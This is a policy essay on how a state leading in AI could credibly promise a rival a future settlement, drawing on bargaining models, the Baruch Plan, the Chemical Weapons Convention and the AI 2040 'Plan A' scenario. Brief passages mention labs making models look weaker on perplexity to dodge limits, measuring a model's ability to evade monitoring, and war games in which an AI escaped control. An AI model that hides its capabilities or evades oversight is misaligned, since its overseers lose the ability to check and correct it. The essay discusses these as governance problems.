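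The last kind of promise sets a date for an existing agreement to expire and for the two sides to negotiate a new one. The leader accepts limits for a few years and then gets its freedom back. The rival benefits in the meantime and can escape terms that turn out badly. The promise is worth little to the rival if the leader spends those years preparing for when the limits end.

### A date without terms

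In the earlier example, the deal is worth 100, and without an agreement the leader would get 40 and the rival 20. On the promised day, the leader could offer the rival 21. That would keep the promise, but the rival would have gained almost nothing by waiting. If the rival refused, the leader could tell its allies that it had tried, and it would be free to wait again. To prevent this, the promise would have to include a minimum offer, such as 35 for the rival.

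A date without terms can also make the race worse. If the settlement will reflect each side's strength on that date, both have a reason to build up strength before it. Economists often model such contests by assuming that each side's share of a prize equals its share of the total effort. With 100 at stake, two equal sides each end up spending 25, so together they spend half the value of the prize. Neither would gain by spending more or less. For example, a side that raised its spending to 30 would win about 54.5 and keep 24.5 after subtracting its spending, slightly less than the 25 it keeps by matching the other.

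In this model, each side spends a quarter of the contested part of the prize. If the promise settled 80 of the 100 in advance and left 20 to depend on strength, each side would spend 5. The two sides could also agree to divide the prize according to their strength on the day of the promise, even if the leader delivered the rival's share years later. Neither could then get a larger share by racing in the meantime, although both might still race for fear that the settlement would collapse.

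An AI race wastes money and creates safety risks. Laboratories rushing to finish a model before the deadline might cut their safety tests short, so a badly written promise could concentrate those risks in the months before the offer.

### Why an early date is easier to keep

In the earlier timing example, a settlement at the start gives the leader 0.556 of the prize, and one in year 5 gives it 0.571. Three quarters of what it could gain by waiting comes after year 15.

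The table applies this to a leader whose date has arrived. The third column shows what the leader would gain or lose by delaying one year, at the same 2% discount rate. The last column shows how confident it must be that its share will surge to nearly 1 by year 20 for holding out until then to be the better choice. This assumes that its share stays where it was if the surge doesn't come.

| Date of settlement | Leader's share | Gain from slipping a year | Confidence needed to hold out to year 20 |
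|---|---|---|---|
| Year 5 | 0.571 | −0.007 | 46% |
| Year 10 | 0.600 | −0.003 | 33% |
| Year 15 | 0.667 | +0.012 | 21% |
| Year 18 | 0.778 | +0.063 | 14% |

In year 5, the leader loses slightly by delaying a year, and it should hold out for the surge only if it thinks the surge is about as likely as not. Its lead has hardly grown by then, so it has little evidence that a surge is coming. In year 18, it can gain 6% of the whole prize by delaying a year, and it has watched its share climb steeply. A leader with ordinary doubts about the surge therefore gives up very little by keeping an early date, but a late date arrives when it is most tempted to break it.

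A leader certain of the surge, however, would get 0.52 in today's terms by settling in year 5 and 0.67 by waiting until the end, so the early date would reduce what it expected to get by more than a fifth. Advocates who are confident that AI will bring a runaway lead therefore have a consistent reason to reject an early date, but they also have the most reason to fear what the rival will do in the meantime.

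The settlement also can't come later than the rival is willing to wait. Suppose the rival could lock in current shares by forcing a showdown today, but would lose 6% of the prize in doing so. If it discounts the future at 2%, it would wait for a settlement in year 5 but not in year 6. If it would lose 20% in the showdown, it would wait until year 15. If it could instead freeze the balance through covert sabotage and lose only 1%, it would not wait even one year unless the leader handed over something immediately.

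### Calendar dates and capability triggers

Far more may change before a date two years away than either side expected. If AI's doubling time fell from a year to six months, AI would become 16 times as capable in those two years instead of four times. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks a burst of breakthroughs in AI training algorithms could come as early as 2027. A date that looked early in the timing example could then turn out to be late.

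The alternative is a *capability trigger*, a promise that falls due when AI reaches a measured level. If progress sped up, the promise would fall due sooner without renegotiation. But both sides would have to accept the same measure, and AI companies were still arguing about one in late 2026. Their proposals concern limits that laboratories would place on themselves, not offers between states, but governments would have the same trouble measuring AI's capabilities.

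OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made the best-known proposal on 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want laboratories to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Before passing each limit, a laboratory would have to show it had adequate safeguards. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what AI systems do.

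Their suggested yardstick is *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. Language models work with short pieces of text called tokens, and perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step. For a text of N tokens, it is

exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ )

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. Lower scores are better. The quantity inside the outer brackets is the model's *loss*, and laboratories usually measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text.

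Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. The education technologist Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. If governments made a promise with the same gaps, the leader could escape it about as easily as an undated one, because it could always argue that AI had not yet reached the limit.

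OpenAI's perplexity scores show why a trigger might be useful. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) finds little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart, but an enormous improvement between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. By this measure, a promise with a three-year deadline could have covered almost no change or a great deal, depending on when it began. Some of the pattern may come from the measurement, since OpenAI used little test data and may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens, but Mowshowitz doubts that this explains all of it.

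#### What perplexity misses

The scores stayed flat during years when AI improved a great deal, which is another reason not to use them. Most of the improvement at OpenAI came from later stages of training, especially reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks such as solving problems or writing code and learns from rewards. Perplexity measured after pretraining doesn't capture these later gains.

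In a 4 December reply to OpenAI's proposal, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but described three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. The Chinese technology news service 凤凰网科技 (Phoenix) reports his figures in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) ("OpenAI proposes a 'speed limit sign' for AI; Anthropic responds that one measure isn't enough"). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

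The second drawback Kaplan describes is that a laboratory could easily make its model's loss look worse without weakening the model, for instance by changing how it trains. The third is that a limit on pretraining would lead laboratories to use more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to make models act against people's intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

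A perplexity trigger could come late, because models can improve while their perplexity stays the same. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compared open-weight reasoning models that had the same perplexity but were released at different times. Their capability rose about 52% as fast as that of the best open-weight models overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If that held more generally, two years without any change in perplexity would still bring roughly a year of normal progress that the trigger would miss. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models, especially if a limit on perplexity pushed laboratories toward other methods.

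Measuring the computing power used in training wouldn't solve the problem. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, many of them far fewer, and some were among the most capable models in the world, as 凤凰网科技 also reports. Alongside loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The last comes closest to what matters for a compounding lead, but it is also the hardest for an outsider to check, as METR found at Anthropic.

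#### Gaming and disputes

In both settings, the side under the obligation has a reason to look weaker than it is. A laboratory would want to seem below the limit so that it could keep building, and a leading state would want to seem below the trigger so that it could put off its offer. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) of the AI Futures Project give a deliberately silly example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. They imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Because it gives zero probability to any text containing a Z, its perplexity is infinite, so it looks weak by that measure.

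Auditors would easily catch that trick, but they might miss subtler ones unless they could read the training code and data and test the model for hidden abilities. People could also disagree in good faith about some cases. Larsen and colleagues ask what should happen if a laboratory trains its model to predict several tokens at once, or changes how it divides up text. They support the proposal on balance, provided a reasonable third party settles such disputes. The United States and China would probably disagree about who counted as reasonable, and the leader would have to let foreigners examine its most valuable software. Pachocki acknowledges that even publishing the scores shows competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands.

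A promise could combine the two methods, making the offer due on a calendar date or when AI reaches an agreed level, whichever comes first. The leader might still hide its progress, but that could delay the offer only until the date. The date would have to be early enough to be tolerable even if the AI-level trigger failed completely. If AI advanced slowly, the leader might have to make its offer sooner than it needed to, but the table suggests it would lose little by doing so.

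### Agreements that expire

A leader that won't sign a permanent deal might still accept a short one. Forethought suggests negotiating in stages. The first agreement would cover only resources likely to be useful within about 20 years, and the two sides would commit to negotiating the rest nearer the end of that period. Each could then sign without binding itself forever, which matters because neither can be sure how its own values or ways of making decisions will change, particularly if its officials come to depend on AI advice they don't fully trust or understand.

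Forethought's example is the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories didn't know how valuable Antarctica's resources would be. Forethought thinks this provision arguably made the treaty possible.

The Antarctic provision let any of the treaty's main parties call a conference to review it from 1991 onward, but the treaty would continue unless the parties changed it. None has called one, and the treaty is still in force. In 1991 the parties instead added a ban on mining. The choice between a review and an expiry would also matter in an AI agreement. If the limits lapsed when talks failed, the leader could end them by letting the talks fail. Limits that continued until both sides replaced them would protect the rival better but give the leader more reason not to sign.

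Forethought sees two problems with a fixed term. If one side is stronger by the time they renegotiate, the new terms will reflect that, and much of the benefit of agreeing early will be lost. And if both sides know the agreement is about to end, they may race for the best bargaining position, which could cause the deal to collapse early. Something like this happened to the naval limits agreed in Washington after the First World War. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the treaty, which bound it until the end of 1936. Its navy had already begun designing the *Yamato*, a battleship about twice the size the treaty allowed.

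The timing example shows how the first problem would grow. Suppose the two countries signed a series of five-year agreements, each dividing the benefits by their relative strength when it began. The rival would get 44% in the first term, then 43%, 40% and 33%. In year 20 it would have almost nothing left to bargain with. A leader that wanted to wait for the final surge could readily accept this, since it would benefit from cooperation in the meantime and keep its full advantage at the end. The rival would get 20 years of shared benefits that it wouldn't have had if the leader had waited without a deal. A single 20-year agreement would give the rival a better share throughout, but it would still expire at the worst time for the rival.

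The rival would be safe at renewal only if each agreement slowed the growth of the lead. If the two sides limited their AI so that the division of strength stayed at 56 to 44, the second negotiation would start from the same division as the first.

But limits on AI can lead to a sudden jump in capabilities later. Larsen and colleagues point out that if laboratories are barred from training stronger models but can keep looking for better methods, they will accumulate improvements they haven't used. When the limit ends, or a company breaks it, those improvements could bring AI most of the way back to where it would have been without any limit. After five peaceful years under an agreement, a rival might see the leader jump ahead within months, or might steal the unused methods and jump ahead itself. Larsen and colleagues would also restrict research on better training methods, though that is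 harder to monitor than a large training run. They note that lifting the limits gradually would soften the jump, and that the years of slower progress might still be worthwhile.

### Promises about bombs, colonies and nerve gas

#### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up under a plan that Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations. An international authority would first take control of uranium and of dangerous nuclear plants, with inspectors to enforce the rules. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had once that system was working. The plan had stages but no dates, so the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and given up its own nuclear program without knowing when the Americans would disarm.

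Five days later Andrei Gromyko made the Soviet counteroffer, a treaty that would ban atomic weapons and require every state to destroy its stocks within three months of the treaty taking effect. It set a fixed date, which Baruch's plan had not, but like that plan it left the other government to bear the uncertainty. Only the United States had atomic weapons, and it would have had to destroy them before there were inspectors to check that nobody else was building any.

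A timetable with a date for every stage, including the arrival of inspectors and the destruction of bombs, might have narrowed the gap. It probably wouldn't have been enough, since Stalin had ordered a crash program in August 1945 to build a bomb and had little wish to let inspectors in. The Americans also had less time than they thought. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, had guessed that the Soviet Union would need about 20 years to build a bomb, but it tested its first in August 1949.

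#### Philippine independence

The United States promised the Philippines independence, at first without a date and later with one. In 1916 Congress declared that it would recognize Philippine independence as soon as the islands had a stable government. President Woodrow Wilson told Congress in 1920 that they had met this condition. The following year his successor, Warren Harding, sent a mission that reported the islands weren't ready. Eighteen years after the first promise, the Philippines was still a colony. The United States, the stronger side, was judging whether its own obligation had come due, much as the leading state would under Aschenbrenner's plan.

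The Tydings–McDuffie Act of 1934 replaced the condition with a timetable. The Philippines would become independent on the fourth of July after a ten-year transition, and the date became 4 July 1946 when the transitional government took office in November 1935. Japan invaded in 1941 and occupied the country for more than three years. Washington kept the date, even though the war would have given it a good excuse for delay.

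Washington had its own reasons to want the date. American farmers disliked competition from Philippine sugar and coconut oil, and labor unions wanted to restrict Filipino immigration. The Philippines was also not a rival, so the United States was not giving up a growing advantage over an opponent. And although the United States kept to the date, it improved its own terms. In 1946 Congress held back most war damage payments until the new republic accepted a trade agreement that gave Americans the same rights as Filipinos to exploit the country's natural resources. A year later the United States obtained 99-year leases on military bases there.

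#### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in April 1997, gave its members ten years to destroy their stocks and allowed an extension of at most five more. It also set interim targets, such as 1% of the most dangerous weapons within three years and 20% within five. The United States and Russia, which had by far the largest stocks, both missed the final deadline of April 2012. By that date the United States had destroyed about 90% of its stock and Russia a little over 60%. Russia was short of money, and Americans living near the storage sites objected to burning nerve gas.

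The agreement survived because inspectors could see the work continuing. The other members let Russia and the United States carry on with additional reporting, and Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023. Intermediate targets helped show, years before the final date, whether a country was running late or breaking its promise. But inspectors could only count what a country had declared. In March 2018, about five months after Russia said it had destroyed its last chemical weapons, Britain blamed it for a nerve agent attack in Salisbury.

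Neither the United States nor Russia gained much by being late, since their generals had little use for aging shells that were dangerous to store. The American program ended 11 years after the last permitted deadline, and the delay hardly changed the balance between the two countries. A state leading in AI would have more reason to delay, because what it owed its rival would grow more valuable to keep. In the timing example, a delay from year 18 to year 19 would take away more than a third of what the rival was due.

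## How a leader could make a dated promise believable

A rival that doubts the leader will act on the promised date has little reason to wait for it. The leader therefore has to show that it will still keep its promise once breaking it has become easy and advantageous. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study a closely related promise. To make a preventive attack on the United States less likely, they ask how it could assure its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it gained a decisive strategic advantage.

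A promise to make an offer by a certain date is easier to check than a promise to leave another country alone. The offer is due only once, everyone can see whether it arrives, and the date can fall before the leader is dominant. The other promise has no end date, and nobody can really test it until the leader has the power to break it. But the leader needs to make both believable, because an offer made on time is worth little to a rival that expects the leader to break the deal later.

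### What a shift in power does to a promise

A penalty large enough to make a government keep its promise today may seem trivial once AI has made that government far richer and stronger. Patell and Guest call this the *power shift problem*. A $100 billion penalty would hurt the United States now, but if AI made its economy ten times larger, the same penalty would matter about as much as $10 billion does today. Good behavior also becomes weaker evidence of how a government will act later, because one that respects other countries while they can retaliate may stop when they can't.

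Intentions can change too, which Patell and Guest call the *type shift problem*. New leaders may take office, or the same leaders may want more once they can get it. Let *p* be the chance that a restrained leader turns aggressive by the time it is dominant, *V* what the rival would lose if that happened, and *c* what a preventive conflict would cost the rival now. In their model, the rival holds off only if

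p ≤ c / V

If the rival would lose 100 from being dominated and 20 from a conflict, it attacks when it sees more than a 20% chance that later leaders will break the promise and dominate it. This holds even if it fully trusts the present leaders. An early date lowers that chance, especially if it falls within the term of the president who makes the promise.

### Public promises

The simplest way to make a promise harder to break is to make it in public, because a government that breaks its word may then lose support at home and trust abroad. In Patell and Guest's model, that loss restrains an aggressive leader only if it is at least as large as the gain from dominance, and they doubt it would be. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the United States seemed to benefit. Other countries punish a broken promise in their later dealings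 with the state that broke it, but a dominant state might hardly need those dealings.

Missing the date could hurt the leader more than that, as long as it still needs its allies to keep up export controls. A public date is also more believable if a delay would hurt some group with influence over the government, as it would have hurt American farmers and labor unions in the Philippine case.

Legislation can make the promise even harder to break. Patell and Guest suggest requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike and tightening the rules on covert action. The president can now limit some covert action reports to eight congressional leaders, and can delay others as long as Congress hears "in a timely fashion". Congress could also require the president to publish the terms of an offer by the promised day. A later Congress could repeal that law, but it would have to do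 so publicly.

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran went further by making a penalty almost automatic. If a participant reported a serious breach, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A leader could similarly arrange for some of its chip export controls to lapse automatically unless it made an offer by the promised date. But even an automatic penalty depends on other governments. When Britain, France and Germany triggered the Iranian mechanism in 2025, Russia and China refused to recognize the renewed sanctions.

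### Why paying up front reveals little

A leader might try to prove its sincerity by making a sacrifice. This works in some disputes because only a sincere government would think the sacrifice worthwhile, but Patell and Guest show why it fails when dominance is at stake.

Suppose a leader would lose 20 in a preventive conflict. An aggressive leader would gain 50 by dominating its rival, while a restrained one would gain nothing. If a sacrifice of 10 would persuade the rival not to attack, the restrained leader makes it, because losing 10 is better than losing 20. The aggressive leader has even more reason to make it, since it ends up 40 ahead instead of 20 behind. The restrained leader would refuse any sacrifice above 20, while the aggressive leader would refuse only one above 70. Since both would make the sacrifice of 10, the rival can't use it to tell which kind of leader it faces.

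Costs that the leader pays over time, such as the upkeep of a foreign military base, have the same weakness if the leader must pay them regardless of what it does later. An aggressive leader would be willing to pay them to reach dominance peacefully.

The leader could give the rival something useful, which the rival would keep even if the leader was insincere. Regular deliveries of computing time, for example, would make waiting more attractive. If the leader could stop the deliveries, a missed delivery would also warn the rival before the main offer was due. The rival might then ask for an explanation, or attack while it still could.

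### Assets held in escrow

A leader could put something valuable in *escrow*, where an independent third party holds it and returns it only if the leader keeps its promise. Because the leader would lose the deposit by breaking its word, the rival doesn't need to know whether the leader is well-meaning. An aggressive leader might sign too, but it would also have a reason to comply.

Suppose the leader could gain 30 by breaking its promise. A deposit of 40 deters it if the third party is certain to keep the money. If the chance is only 60%, the leader expects to lose 24 and does better to break the promise. Deterring it would then take a deposit of more than 50.

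A fixed deposit becomes a weaker guarantee as the leader's economy grows. Suppose the leader would gain 30 by breaking its promise but lose a deposit of 40. If everything at stake grows with the economy at 3% a year, the gain takes almost ten years to reach 40. If the economy doubles every year, the gain reaches 40 in five months and 240 after three years, while the deposit is still 40.

Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI can't make more abundant, such as prized historical artifacts. But the leader could stop adding to the deposit, and a government that no longer cared about its promise might not care much about losing the artifacts either.

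The deposit a dated offer needs depends on the date and on what the leader expects. In the earlier timing example, a leader that ignores the date can hold out until year 20, when its share may surge to nearly the whole prize. Using the same 2% discount rate, the table shows how much of the prize the leader would have to forfeit on the due date to make holding out a bad choice. The last column assumes that the leader's share stays the same if there is no surge.

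| Date of the offer | Deposit needed if the leader is sure of the surge | Deposit needed if it thinks the surge is 50% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Year 5 | 17% | 1% |
| Year 10 | 22% | 6% |
| Year 15 | 24% | 9% |

A leader with real doubts about its future could therefore back an early date by putting fairly little at risk. A leader sure of winning would have to risk about a sixth of the prize even in year 5, which it would probably find unacceptable.

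Someone must also decide when to return the deposit. Patell and Guest point out that a leader could wait until it had its assets back and then turn on its rival. This matters less for a promise to make an offer, because the third party can return the deposit once the leader has offered the agreed minimum. But the rival then has no protection if the leader accepts a deal and later breaks it.

For longer protection, they suggest that the leader keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. The leader would never need to take the chips back, and the host country could seize or destroy them if the leader broke its promise. A dominant leader might try to recover the chips by force. But if the host was ready to destroy them at the first sign of aggression, the leader would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time, which is harder than striking the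 rival alone.

### Removing the option to break the promise

The strongest assurance would make the feared action impossible. Patell and Guest call this a *foreclosure guarantee*. The leader might build AI systems that can't design decisive weapons, or that refuse to help attack another country. It could begin by writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into its *model specifications*, the documents in which developers set out how their AI should behave. It could also fit weapons with locks that let them fire only after an enemy attack, or that disable them inside a rival's borders.

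These guarantees face severe technical problems. Developers can't yet make AI reliably refuse forbidden requests, and a system that did refuse them might still help to build a successor that didn't. Ordinary scientific research could produce dangerous weapons, so a guarantee strict enough to prevent this might also block useful research. A lock that permits only retaliation has to determine whether an attack has taken place, and both sides would have reasons to feed it false information. A lock based on location is simpler because it only has to detect where the weapon is.

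The rival would also have to verify that the AI systems it could inspect were safe and that the leader had no secret ones. The second claim is much harder to prove.

A promise about timing needs a narrower guarantee, because the leader only has to give up the benefit of delay. For instance, its chips could stop running large training jobs after the due date unless the rival confirmed that it had received the offer. The rival might withhold confirmation to extract better terms, so it would be safer to have a neutral party confirm receipt. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that flexible hardware controls of this kind could take several years to develop.

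### When a modest assurance is enough

Patell and Guest think it would be very difficult to reassure a rival that is certain the leader will become dominant and will want to use its power. Doing so might require both a major political effort and technical breakthroughs. They are more hopeful about reassuring a rival that is unsure whether AI can bring a decisive advantage, whether the United States will get one, and whether the country would use it to threaten others.

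An example shows how much this uncertainty helps, using the earlier threshold at which the rival attacks if the danger exceeds 20%. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, an 80% chance that the leader will get it if so, and a 60% chance that the leader would then use it to dominate. The overall danger is 24%, so the rival attacks. If the leader's assurances reduce the chance that it would use the advantage to dominate from 60% to 45%, the danger falls to 18% and the rival waits. If the rival were certain that the leader would gain a decisive advantage, the assurances would have to reduce that chance to 20%.

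The assurances may also need to last only a few years if the rival expects to catch up or find another source of strength, which suits a promise with an early date. But a government that has been saying publicly that its lead will become decisive and permanent makes its own promise harder to believe, and it may have to tone down those claims if it wants its rival to wait.

### Agreeing before the lead is decisive

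The leader could also make the deal now, so that the rival never has to rely on an offer from a state that has already won. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a detailed scenario in which the United States and China do this. The scenario is a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the two governments act in 2029, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

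Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the AI 2027 scenario, describes an agreement between the two governments in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Both would forbid rapid intelligence explosions and publish how companies train their AI. Companies in other countries could then catch up, so no one government or firm would gain an overwhelming advantage. If the agreement collapsed, each side could destroy the computing power the other had built since signing it.

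An agreement that keeps the balance of power from shifting far enough for either side to win addresses the cause of the commitment problem. Neither side would have to trust the other's intentions after a victory, because the agreement is meant to prevent one.

#### Checking the data centers

In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander (2026), a blogger who contributed some of the scenario's text, describes how the two countries would check each other. Inspectors would first make sure chip factories sold only to licensed customers. The governments would then use sales records and the visible size of large data centers to trace existing chips, and move them to sites that both sides could audit. Kokotajlo's team estimates that this would account for 98.5% of the chips. The rest would take more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage.

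Kokotajlo argues that people who fear secret projects should worry even more about an open race, because if a small hidden cluster could reach superintelligence in two years, today's largest data centers could do it in months. That is a good argument for slowing the large projects, but it doesn't show that an agreement could survive a secret project.

Kokotajlo estimates that the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and that monitoring would then add 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data center. A crash program might have the equipment ready in six to 18 months. Until then, inspectors could visit data centers and check that the chips were switched off, though the companies would lose the revenue from serving customers.

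Smuggling could hinder an agreement even if both governments wanted one. China can't account for smuggled chips it can't find, and the United States might assume China had hidden them. Better tracking would therefore help China prove its good faith.

Verification would also be easier for some uses of AI than for others. Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expect severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons. They find that near-term research and policy changes could make later agreements cheaper to verify and less of a security risk. A leader that promises an offer in several years could start this work immediately, and the rival could see whether it did.

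#### Computing power as a hostage

A long pause is also dangerous because data centers keep growing while governments limit what companies do with them. If the agreement failed, both sides would resume the race with far more computing power. Kokotajlo suggests that work that would have taken a year at the start of the pause might then take a month.

Kokotajlo's team proposes letting each country destroy the other's new data centers without a war. The chips might need regular codes from the rival to keep working. The United States could also build its new data centers in Mongolia, and China could build its own in Canada, where the other side could reach them more easily. Kokotajlo would use both methods and is open to other host countries.

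This works like an escrow that grows with the economy. As AI becomes more valuable, each country has more to lose by breaking the agreement. But a country that punished a violation by destroying its rival's computing power would invite the rival to do the same, so growth also makes the punishment harder to carry out.

Suppose a country would lose 100 if its rival won a race to superintelligence, and 30 if retaliation destroyed its own exposed computing power. If destroying the rival's data centers would certainly stop the race and bring that retaliation, the country should do it when it thinks the rival has more than a 30% chance of winning. Once its computing power is worth 60, it should wait until the chance is above 60%. A rival could exploit that hesitation by advancing in small steps. Kokotajlo accepts that a country might call the other's bluff, but he thinks it would do so only if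 the danger seemed fairly low.

Tom Davidson of Forethought has proposed restricting new data centers and allowing more progress in software instead. If the agreement failed, both countries would need time to build more data centers. Kokotajlo calls this reasonable but points out that governments can destroy chips, while nobody can uninvent an algorithm. Extra chips would also let developers use safer methods that need more computing power.

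### What Plan A asks the leader to give up

Under Plan A, the United States would give up its lead in algorithms, which Kokotajlo calls "a serious concession to China". He thinks Chinese intelligence services are probably getting many American methods already, in which case the concession is smaller than it looks. The United States would also give up the chance to race ahead and the security of having all its new data centers at home. The agreement would lock in the American advantage in computing power.

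Kokotajlo gives three reasons why the United States might accept the plan. It could lose control of its own AI. A president or company chief who controlled superintelligence could end American democracy, so most Americans have reason to fear winning the race as well as losing it. Other countries might also start a war to avoid being dominated. Someone who doubts one of these dangers could still support the plan because of another.

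These reasons are strong, but the United States could accept all of them and still put off the deal for another year. Kokotajlo guessed that the United States was the country less likely to want an agreement, because a leading country is more likely to think that things are fine and that it should keep going. Plan A would make the leader's promise more believable, but the leader would still have a reason to wait.

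Alexander openly acknowledges that the scenario assumes America "makes only good choices" while other countries follow their interests. This lets Kokotajlo's team explore what a wise government could achieve, but it leaves unexplained why a leader that expects better terms later would sign now.

His team has run about 100 war games with invited players. Those representing the two governments sometimes agreed to shut AI down, but usually too late, often after an AI had escaped. About ten games started with both countries having already agreed to something like Plan A, and those went much better on average. In one that failed, a new American administration lifted the restrictions and raced ahead. The games can't show how likely an agreement is, but that failure illustrates how a country's intentions can change with its government.

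### The critics' case

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A assumes the political will it needs. A shared fear of AI doesn't settle how two governments should divide power. Sharing algorithms and letting Chinese companies catch up would appeal to Beijing, but those are the terms Washington is most likely to reject. If the agreement kept the United States decisively ahead, China would see it as containment. Inspectors who can check whether a country is obeying an agreement still can't give it a reason to stay in one it dislikes.

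Friedman also thinks the plan overestimates what the two governments can do. An American president can't reorganize private data centers alone, since Congress, the courts and the states all have a say. The Chinese government can direct companies more easily, but it is poorly suited to opening military-linked research to outsiders. Friedman says that, by the project's own assessment, core work on inspection and monitoring is behind schedule or hasn't started. One side might also be tempted to seize or destroy data centers in exposed places before the other acted.

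The LessWrong post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes except bargaining and, as a last resort, destroying computing power. At one point in the scenario, American regulators want to ban a Chinese training method, and the two presidents settle it by arguing and making threats. A government would want clearer rules before it put much of its economy at its rival's mercy. The post adds that experts may disagree about whether an intelligence explosion has begun, whereas a missile launch is visible. One country might even use its power to destroy computing for reasons unrelated to AI safety, if it thought the other would suffer more.

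The post also argues that China probably wouldn't feel a need for such an intrusive agreement. China leads in batteries, industrial robots and electricity production, and its leaders may not believe that an AI gap of about eight months will decide everything. Kokotajlo replies that whichever country is falling behind will have more reason to want a deal, so the United States would become more willing if China caught up. He also says his team would welcome a better dispute procedure, and that even a loose agreement is better than an unrestricted race.

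According to Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the loudest objection to the plan is that superintelligence isn't coming soon, so there is no reason to give up so much to slow it down. If that is right, the leader also has less to gain by postponing an ordinary deal.

Kokotajlo's team puts the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at only 5–20%, according to 80,000 Hours. Friedman cites the team's estimate that an agreement would have about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Alexander points to New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, which Russia suspended in 2023 and which expired in 2026.

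Kokotajlo has since changed his mind and now thinks the United States should start by regulating its own AI companies, then ask China to do the same. For example, companies might have to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research and training, compared with perhaps half for each today. He guesses this would slow American progress by 25% to 50%. He thinks China would catch up only a little, because so much of its progress depends on copying American work.

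If the leader limited its own AI development, China would learn more about its intentions than from an ordinary up-front payment. Slowing down reduces the leader's chance of dominance, so an aggressive government would lose more by it than a restrained one. China could also see the effect before signing anything. But the leader would be giving up some of the advantage it hoped to bargain with, and a new government could remove the limit.

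Friedman favors smaller steps, such as limited inspections, concessions that either side can reverse, and laws that could survive a change of government. A leader could use the same steps to support a dated offer. It might open one civilian data center to inspectors in the first year, place some chips abroad in the second, and publish its terms in the third. The rival could then judge the leader by its record so far, and the leader could stop at any point if the rival failed to do its part.
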